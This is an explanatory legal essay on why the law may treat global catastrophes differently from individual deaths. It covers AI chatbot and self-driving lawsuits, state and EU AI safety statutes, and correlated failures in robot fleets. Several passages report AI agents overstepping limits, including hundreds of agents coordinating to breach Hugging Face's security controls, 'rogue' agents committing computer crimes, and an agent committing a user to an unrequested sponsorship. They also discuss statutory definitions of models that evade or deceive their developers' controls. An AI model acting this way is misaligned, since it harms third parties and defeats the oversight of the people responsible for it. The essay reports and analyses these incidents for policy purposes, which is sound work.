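# Why the law might treat global catastrophes differently from individual harms, with AI and robotics as the test case

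## How does the law deal with a single death, and what does that system assume?

When one person wrongfully causes another's death, the state may prosecute, the family may sue for money, and a regulator may tighten the rules on the activity that led to the death. Lawyers developed these responses for harms that strike one person or a few at a time. Some legal scholars, and lately legislators writing laws on artificial intelligence, have begun to ask whether the same responses can cope with an accident that kills thousands of people, the collapse of a society, or human extinction. Others doubt that such disasters need a separate body of law. Judging between these views requires knowing how the ordinary system works and what conditions it depends on.

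### Punishment, compensation and prevention

A killing may be a crime. English law, the ancestor of most American criminal law, treats it as murder if the killer intended to kill or to do grievous bodily harm. Without that intention it can still be manslaughter, for instance when the victim dies from a dangerous criminal act or from gross negligence. The prosecutor has to prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant's conduct caused the death. A conviction leads to punishment and usually brings the victim's family little or no money.

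The family can seek money through tort law, the part of civil law that lets someone who has been wronged recover damages from whoever is responsible. The most common tort is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. The carelessness must also be closely enough linked to the harm, a requirement American lawyers call proximate cause. Courts test this mainly by asking whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. The claimant only has to show that all this is more likely than not, so families sometimes win damages over a death for which no jury would convict.

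Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. It applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which sometimes hurt people no matter how careful the operator is. It also applies to defective products. In California, a product's design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers it knew about or could have discovered. If a defendant acted with malice or conscious disregard for safety, a court may add punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter.

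Lawyers call prosecutions and damages ex post remedies because they follow the harm. Regulation mostly works ex ante, before the harm occurs. Agencies license drivers, require trials of a medicine before anyone can sell it, and order recalls before the next crash. But ex post remedies can also help prevent harm. A manufacturer that expects to pay for the deaths it causes has a reason to spend money preventing them, and many economists regard this deterrent effect as the main purpose of tort law.

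### How families gained the right to sue

For centuries the English common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, did not compensate a family for a death itself. The victim's personal claims ended at death, and relatives had no claim of their own. A defendant could therefore owe more for crippling someone than for killing them. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned, bruising Baker and injuring his wife, who died about a month later. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that a civil court could not treat the death of a human being as an injury. Baker could recover for his bruises, but for his distress and the loss of his wife's company only until she died.

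Railways made this rule hard to accept. As deaths on the lines mounted in the 1830s and the companies seemed indifferent, coroners' juries revived a nearly forgotten remedy, the deodand. Under it, the owner of an object that had caused a death forfeited the object or its value, which was much higher for a locomotive than for a cart. In August 1846, two Acts became law within eight days of each other. One abolished the deodand, and the other, the Fatal Accidents Act, for the first time allowed relatives in England and Wales to recover damages from the person whose wrong had caused a death.

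American states had to pass similar statutes because American judges had adopted the old rule. In *Mobile Life Insurance Co. v. Brame*, which the US Supreme Court decided in January 1878, an insurer sued the man who had killed its policyholder to recover the payout. The insurer lost because only a statute could create a civil claim for a death, and no statute gave one to an insurer. A death can cost many people money, but the law has never given most of them a claim.

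Those who do have a claim recover for their own losses. *Franklin v South Eastern Railway*, an early case under the 1846 Act, concerned a father who was paid 3s. 6d. a week to carry coals to hospital wards. He could not manage the work, so his son did it for him until the son died. The court held that a relative must have had a "reasonable expectation of pecuniary benefit" from the person who died. The son's unpaid help counted, and the father recovered its value. Many modern statutes add a sum for lost companionship, and some let the estate claim for the victim's own suffering before death. But in most places no part of the award compensates for the years of life the victim lost, so the wrongdoer may owe little if the victim had no dependants.

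### Deaths linked to chatbots and self-driving cars

Families are now using these rules against AI companies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued its maker, OpenAI, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing cut the conversations off, even though the company had built ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies causing the death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*,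 2025).

The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy, ruling on a petition for coordination, grouped it with eleven other suits and halted all twelve until a single trial judge took charge (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More suits are on their way into the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints against the company on October 13 and 14 alone. Private plaintiffs brought five, and state attorneys general brought eight. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims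 about safety, and they do not need a bereaved relative as a plaintiff.

Strict products liability depends on whether a chatbot is a "product", which remains unsettled. The case that came closest to settling it is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son, a user of the Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge let her design-defect claims proceed in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Even under the first interpretation, the ruling gives later courts little guidance because it decided only that the claims could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree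 to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports, and the case ended without a decision on the merits.

Cars that steer themselves have produced similar suits. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. Her relatives sued Tesla and the driver within days (ABC7 San Francisco, *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company*, 2026). They claim that Tesla designed its driver-assistance system defectively (Stan, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026). Driver assistance still leaves a human at the wheel, so there are two defendants and a dispute about which of them was in control. The driver says that Autopilot was on, while Tesla's head of AI blamed a manual intervention (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026).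 As of the latest reports, also from June 2026, no court had ruled on the suit.

Tesla has settled an older case over a pedestrian who died in Arizona in 2023 in a crash involving its Full Self-Driving software, as Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*. Settlements like this one and Garcia's pay the family sooner and spare it a trial, but they leave no finding on whether the software was defective and set no precedent for later cases.

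### Six things that have to be true

The law-review note *Litigating Catastrophe* quotes the law professor Douglas Kysar, who describes the standard tort case as one in which "A wrongfully, directly, and exclusively injures B". This is individual harm, which identifiable people suffer and which a court can trace to a cause and compensate case by case. The system can handle such a harm only if roughly six things are true.

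1. There is an identifiable victim.
2. Someone can trace the harm to a cause, and the cause to a defendant.
3. The defendant can pay.
4. A court is open and can enforce its judgment.
5. Somebody survives who has the right to sue.
6. Similar accidents recur, so that judges, insurers, engineers and regulators can learn from the earlier ones.

Tracing the cause of even a single death can be hard, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows. It gets harder with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The user did not choose that route and the developer could not have predicted it, so foreseeability is an awkward test for either of them. One reply is that courts should ask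 only whether failures of this general type were foreseeable, which they plainly are. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle the harder question of how to divide the blame between user and developer. To decide that, Yao would have courts rely on the log of what the user and the agent did.

California's statute AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

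### Global catastrophic and existential risk

Two terms from outside the law mark the upper end of the scale. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković define global catastrophic risks as those that could inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They left the boundary vague on purpose but gave some markers: an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would fall short, and a pandemic that killed 10 million would qualify. (California's AI statute SB 53 sets its own line for "catastrophic risk" far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.)

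Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would count even if many people survived.

Global catastrophic risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. *Litigating Catastrophe* treats climate change as a global catastrophic risk, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of its leading to human extinction within a century at only about 1 in 1,000. For all existential risks together, Ord's figure is 1 in 6 by the end of the century, with AI and engineered pandemics among the main sources. These figures are Ord's careful judgment, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate them.

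### Which assumptions fail first

As the number of deaths grows, the defendant's ability to pay probably fails first. The chance to learn from repetition disappears next, followed by functioning courts and finally survivors. The ability to identify victims and trace causes does not fit neatly into this order because it depends more on the kind of harm than on its size.

Software might kill thousands of people in at least two ways. In the first, one fault brings down many vehicles or hospital systems on the same day. This is correlated harm, in which many injuries occur together because they share one cause. It can be easier to trace than a single suicide, since a court need only establish the cause once. The lawyers who asked for the ChatGPT suits to be coordinated made a similar point on a small scale when they argued that the suits involved the same defendants, the same product and even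 the same version.

In the second, the harm is visible only in statistics. The same lawyers put ChatGPT's audience at more than 700 million people a week in August 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, some 63,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year. If, as a hypothetical, a chatbot raised that rate by 5 percent, about 3,000 more people would die, but any one family could show only a 1-in-20 chance that the chatbot had made the difference. A civil court requires better than even odds. Unless the record of a particular conversation supplied stronger evidence, every one of those families' claims would fail and the company would owe them nothing.

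When claims succeed, the defendant's ability to pay limits compensation. At an assumed $10 million per death, 1,000 deaths would cost $10 billion, which a very large company might survive. A hundred thousand deaths would cost $1 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. Courts can handle large numbers of claims better than companies can, by grouping suits and appointing lead lawyers, as in the ChatGPT cases. When private claims are too many or too weak, a state can sue in its own name.

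Learning from experience is less reliable than it looks. Parliament acted in 1846 after years of railway deaths, but nobody will have a comparable series of global catastrophes to study. Smaller accidents of the same type may fill part of the gap, though how much a small failure teaches about a very large one is an open question. Litigation has already reached events that some people regard as early warnings. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa, as Bernard and Hendrix note, brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Repetition can also teach the wrong lesson. American courts generally protect the US Forest Service from suits over how it fights a fire, but some have allowed suits over fires that it lit on purpose to clear fuel and then lost control of. As *Litigating Catastrophe* argues,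 liability then falls on the precaution that would make the worst fires less likely.

A global catastrophe would strain the courts. Collecting damages takes judges, records, a functioning bank and somebody to enforce the order. The servers holding the interaction logs that Yao would have courts rely on would also need to survive. Slow catastrophes leave these institutions and records intact but divide the cause among too many parties. When San Francisco and Oakland sued the five largest investor-owned oil companies over rising seas, they attributed only about 11 percent of historic fossil-fuel emissions to all five combined.

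Extinction would also remove the last condition, that someone survives to bring a claim. The result would be much like the 1808 rule in *Baker v Bolton*, under which a person who caused a death owed little because the person with the best claim was dead and nobody else had one. The Fatal Accidents Act fixed this by giving the relatives a claim. That would not help if the relatives were dead as well, so a company whose product ended humanity would in practice owe less than one whose car hit a single pedestrian. Nobody would be left to prosecute the company either. Any protection the law can offer against extinction therefore has to come beforehand, from a regulator or from a court willing to act before anyone has died.

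## What do AI laws count as a catastrophe, and what follows?

Regulators who are supposed to act before a disaster need to know which disasters the law covers. American legislators writing AI laws have mostly defined them by thresholds for casualties and financial damage, and by a short list of causes. The casualty threshold gets most of the public attention, but the other conditions often exclude more disasters.

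### How California arrived at 50 casualties

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, covered "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI model committed with little human oversight. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or set a minimum number, and it also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

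Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His reasons appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but by September it had been lowered to more than 50. That change widened the law, but the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists many others that narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. For example, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

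AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging over $1 billion of property. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

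- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires more than 50, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would be enough. Because the alternative threshold is $1 billion in property damage, one death or serious injury counts about as much as $20 million in damage. The July draft had the same dollar threshold but about twice the casualty threshold, so the figure was $10 million. The law excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity and harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

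The single-incident requirement excludes far more than any of these details. The hypothetical chatbot that causes about 3,000 extra suicides a year exceeds the casualty threshold 60 times over. SB 53 still would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths happen one at a time, in separate conversations, and none of the listed causes fits them. The July draft might have come a little closer, because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it too had a list of causes. In California, then, even a very large number of deaths must come from one incident to count, and whether the harm is permanent makes no difference.

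### What the label obliges a company to do

SB 53 mostly requires companies to document and report catastrophic risks from their models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

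The law sets no maximum level of risk. A developer that finds a serious danger in its model can still comply if it deals with the danger as its own framework provides and then releases the model. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the rules, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

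New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had a stricter test of causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of that conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended Act largely follows California's definition.

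Illinois used the same model for SB 315, which it enacted in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. (A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, used a casualty line for nearly the opposite purpose, to limit what developers owe.)

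### The federal draft and the fate of the state laws

Congress may replace these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles the states' except that the harm need not come from a single incident. If one fault killed a few people in each of many places, the developer might therefore have to count those deaths together. The draft also covers critical safety incidents that have not yet harmed anyone, and it would require large developers to hire licensed auditors.

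In exchange, it would override for three years any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists exceptions for laws of general application, laws on how people use or deploy AI, and common-law remedies. A family like the Raines could presumably still sue OpenAI for negligence, while the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would probably lapse. The draft would displace the special state rules on catastrophe and leave the ordinary law of individual harm mostly intact.

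Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI supports the draft's federal duties but not the amount of state law it would override in exchange. For that reason, his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft "net-negative as written", though also the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. Nobody had formally introduced the draft as of December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An earlier attempt to block state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill.

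### Definitions without a number

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without a mass-casualty figure. The term means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

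A single death counts as a "serious incident", as does serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Under the Code, developers must always assess four systemic risks. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) have rough counterparts in California's list, but harmful manipulation does not.

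So the EU uses separate tests for two decisions that California makes with one definition: it chooses which models need close attention based on their capabilities and reach, and which events a company must report based on whether anyone was seriously harmed. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Despite these differences, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus between American states and other governments on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

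The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, is the American statute that comes closest to the philosophers' sense of catastrophe. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It also defines a "catastrophic incident", which covers disasters with extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption in an area. The Act requires the federal government to assess these risks and plan for the basic needs of the population after a catastrophic incident, but it doesn't regulate companies. The research organisation RAND produced the first assessment in 2024, covering AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and rapid climate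 change.

The 2022 Act's definition of "existential risk" is narrower than Bostrom's, because a permanent collapse that left survivors would not qualify. Since Congress defined the term, a court applying the Act would not need to determine its ordinary meaning. Courts usually rely on ordinary meaning when a statute does not define a word. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter have tested what ordinary people take "existential risk" to mean, and their findings are relevant to any future statute or treaty that uses the phrase without defining it.

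### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer Newsweek interviewed, describes hundreds of agents coordinating with each other and getting around security controls. The hack was the best known of dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents that AI companies disclosed that year.

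It is not clear that OpenAI had to tell California about it. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) raises the doubt without explaining it, but the text of SB 53 shows why it arises. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the known damage was far below $1 billion or 50 casualties. Two others, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control, count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and none was reported.

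The remaining possibility is a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer for the state could argue that agents capable of a coordinated break-in fit this description. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that breaking into somebody else's system is different from deceiving OpenAI, or that the episode did not make 50 casualties more likely.

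The July 2025 draft would have left much less room for argument. It counted loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", and the cost of cleaning up after a break-in might well have qualified. Legislators removed those words in the amendments that limited several categories to incidents with actual physical harm. The dispute over Hugging Face therefore has less to do with the number 50 than with the less noticed decision to require physical harm before an incident counts.

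Members of Congress seem to have drawn a similar lesson before most of the year's disclosures. In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm.

### Fifty people or one?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's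 control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model.

The threshold was easy to criticize. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarks that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that technology companies would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the AI governance consultant Neely (2026) replies that a threshold for using one particular power does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Similarly, burglary is not allowed just because murder law does not apply to it.

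This reply works well for SB 53 but less well for Anthropic's draft. Under SB 53, a company whose model kills 40 people still faces every other law in California. Anthropic's draft would have barred federal agencies and officials outside the Commerce Department from suspending a model. If the department had foreseen 40 deaths rather than 51, no federal official could have suspended the model, even if the deaths were certain. Private suits might still have followed, but mostly after the deaths.

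Safety advocates objected more to the procedure than to the number. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first need to win a court case, possibly within days. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Requiring a judge's approval has some merit, since an agency could misuse the power to stop a product that millions of people rely on. But a hearing takes time, and the draft applies only when the danger is already imminent. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". The partial rewrite it promised concerns the wording that overrides state laws, which it conceded was "not precise enough".

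California may move the other way. AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower the state's threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and explicitly cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers and let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

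Bauer-Kahan's main reason is the pace of AI development. She told CalMatters that models are moving "faster than we expected" (La, 2026, *Is one death from AI too many?*). Wiener supports lowering the threshold in his own law and said that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024 (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*). Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project, which backs the bill, thinks SB 53 may have made Californians somewhat safer, "but certainly not safe".

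Opponents of a low threshold can reuse the arguments critics made against SB 53, that the evidence was too thin to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 have weakened the first argument. The second is stronger against AB 1 than it was against SB 53, because AB 1 adds powers to stop a model, and using them mistakenly would be expensive.

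A line of one also changes what the definition does. With hundreds of millions of people using a chatbot every week, its developer can nearly always foresee that somebody will die in connection with it. The number then filters out almost nothing, and the rest of the definition has to distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary accident. AB 1 already leans that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, notes that it treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. Nobody needs to count casualties to apply that. (A companion bill, SB 27, would let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research.)

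A low threshold makes most sense for reports, which cost a company little and are most useful early. A higher one makes more sense for an order that stops a model, though that decision should take into account both how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. None of these laws and bills puts a number on likelihood. They use words like "material" and "imminent", so a regulator or judge has to work out how to treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths and a near-certainty of 100 deaths, which have about the same expected toll.

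### One incident under each definition

Suppose a frontier model escapes from its developer's test environment and disables a hospital network's computers. Forty patients die within a day, nobody else is seriously hurt, and the damage comes to $200 million. Assume also that the law in question applies where the hospitals are.

| Law or bill | Do 40 deaths reach its line? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
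| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear, since "mass casualties" has no definition | A report within 72 hours and possible penalties tied to the cost of training |
| SB 53 | No | A report within 15 days, because loss of control caused a death |
| RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | No | Much the same report, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, as a "serious incident" | A report within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
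| 2022 US Act | Not as a global catastrophic risk | No duty on the company |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not on their own | Probably a report within 15 days, since no harm is needed |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A court could block the model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties |
| AB 1 | Yes | A report within 24 hours and a possible emergency order |

The laws' reporting duties are more alike than their casualty thresholds suggest. SB 53 requires companies to plan for risks of more than 50 casualties, but they must report even a single death caused by loss of control of an AI model. Critics are therefore wrong to say that the law ignores anything under 50 deaths.

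However, the duty to report depends on the cause. Suppose the 40 people die because a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a frontier model's expert help. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and nobody stole its weights. Under SB 53, the developer would then have to report only if the deaths resulted from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It could argue that 40 deaths are below the threshold of 51. The state could answer that the definition concerns the size of the risk, not the final toll, and that the same nerve agent could have killed 400 people on a less windy day. The state seems to have the better reading, but a company that wanted to stay quiet would have an excuse not to report.

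The same distinction affects Anthropic's draft. Forty deaths in one hospital network would be strong evidence that the next incident could kill more than 50, so the Commerce Department might well win its case. The department would have a harder time winning before the first incident, when the evidence would be test results and expert forecasts.

The families of the 40 patients could still sue. If damages were $10 million per death, the total would be $400 million, which the largest AI companies could pay. The cause would be easier to prove than in most of the chatbot suicide cases, and the courts would still be operating.

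### Why the lines are so far below a global catastrophe

The 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's pandemic example are 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 deaths and 10 million times AB 1's threshold of one. The death toll from human extinction would be about 160 million times California's threshold. About 100 people die on American roads on an ordinary day, and one airliner crash can kill more than 50.

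A threshold of 50 is too low to mark the point at which ordinary liability stops working. At $10 million each, 51 deaths come to about $510 million. A large developer could pay that, and the victims' relatives could still sue and courts could still enforce the judgment. The better justification for a special rule at this level is that the incidents on California's list may be early versions of something much larger. A model that evades its developer and kills 51 people has shown an ability that could kill many more, whereas an airliner crash usually gives no warning of a larger disaster.

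A low threshold also covers the largest catastrophes. Any risk that an escaped model will end humanity is also a risk that it will kill more than 50 people, so a company that looks for the smaller harm has to consider much the same weapons, cyberattacks and failures of control. Legislators can vote for such a law without agreeing on whether the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is Ord's 1 in 6 or close to zero. The state can also check compliance against actual events. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a regulator might not see a qualifying event until it was too late to use the information. Courts and engineers normally learn from repeated events, and reports of smaller incidents supply some of that repetition, but they help only with catastrophes that smaller incidents precede.

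Some global catastrophes would not meet SB 53's definition. If people gradually handed control of armies, companies and governments to AI systems and could not take it back, the loss might be permanent and worldwide without any single incident that killed more than 50 people. The definition fits sudden disasters much better than slow ones, and lowering the death threshold would not change that.

The other drawback of a threshold is that the law treats all risks above it the same. Under SB 53's operative rules, a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of human extinction lead to the same duties and the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Companies may set several tiers of risk in their frameworks, but the law does not require it. The legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but only in its opening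 statement of intent.

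## Is it worse when the same number of deaths happen at once?

Under SB 53's single-incident rule, the same number of deaths can count as a catastrophe if they happen together but not if they happen separately. This distinction is hard to judge from real disasters, because they are usually both larger and more sudden than ordinary accidents. It is easier to judge from cases where the expected number of deaths is the same and only their timing differs.

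### Two fleets of a million robots

Suppose a country has a million household robots that fail independently of one another. Each robot has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone for reasons specific to that robot, such as a worn joint. The fleet kills 10 people in an average year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is about 3. More than 19 years in 20 would have between 4 and 16 deaths, and a year with 50 would practically never happen.

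In the linked fleet, every robot runs the same software, which has a hidden fault. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that something triggers the fault and the robots kill 10,000 people; otherwise they kill nobody. The expected toll is again 10 deaths a year (10,000 × 0.001), but the standard deviation is about 316 (10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999)).

Suppose 10 million people live or work near the robots and face equal risks. Each has a 1-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year, whichever fleet the country buys. Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer either fleet.

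### How copied software links failures

Most older machines resemble the independent fleet. One driver's lapse of attention doesn't make other drivers lapse in the same minute. But every copy of a piece of software contains the same mistakes, so copies that meet the same unusual situation tend to fail in the same way.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a small case of this in Phoenix in December 2023. One of its cars hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo traced both collisions to one error in how its software predicted the movement of towed vehicles, and in February 2024 it announced a recall covering 444 cars.

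Central updates also link failures, because a company can introduce a new fault everywhere on the same day. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for the machines that had already installed it. Withdrawing a dangerous update would also be too late for robots that had already installed it.

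AI models have both features. A developer may run millions of copies of one model with identical weights, so an input that tricks one copy will often trick the others.

The same links also improve safety. Waymo could correct every car after two minor collisions, which is impossible with human drivers. Shared software may therefore lower the average number of deaths while making it possible for many people to die at once. A regulator weighing those two effects needs to know whether simultaneous deaths should count for more than the same number of separate ones.

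### Counting deaths or weighting them

Government economists usually give no extra weight to deaths that happen at once. They multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount regulators assign to preventing one expected death. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, put the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at about $8 million. On this additive view, preventing all the deaths from either robot fleet is worth $80 million a year.

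The alternative is catastrophe aversion, a preference for the risk whose death toll varies less when expected deaths are the same. One way to express it is to score an accident that kills N people as N raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the additive view, and any higher power gives catastrophe aversion. With a power of 1.2, an accident that kills 10,000 people scores about 63,000. The linked fleet has a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident each year, so it scores 63 a year, compared with 10 for the independent fleet, whose deaths come one at a time. With a power of 2, the linked fleet scores 100,000 a year.

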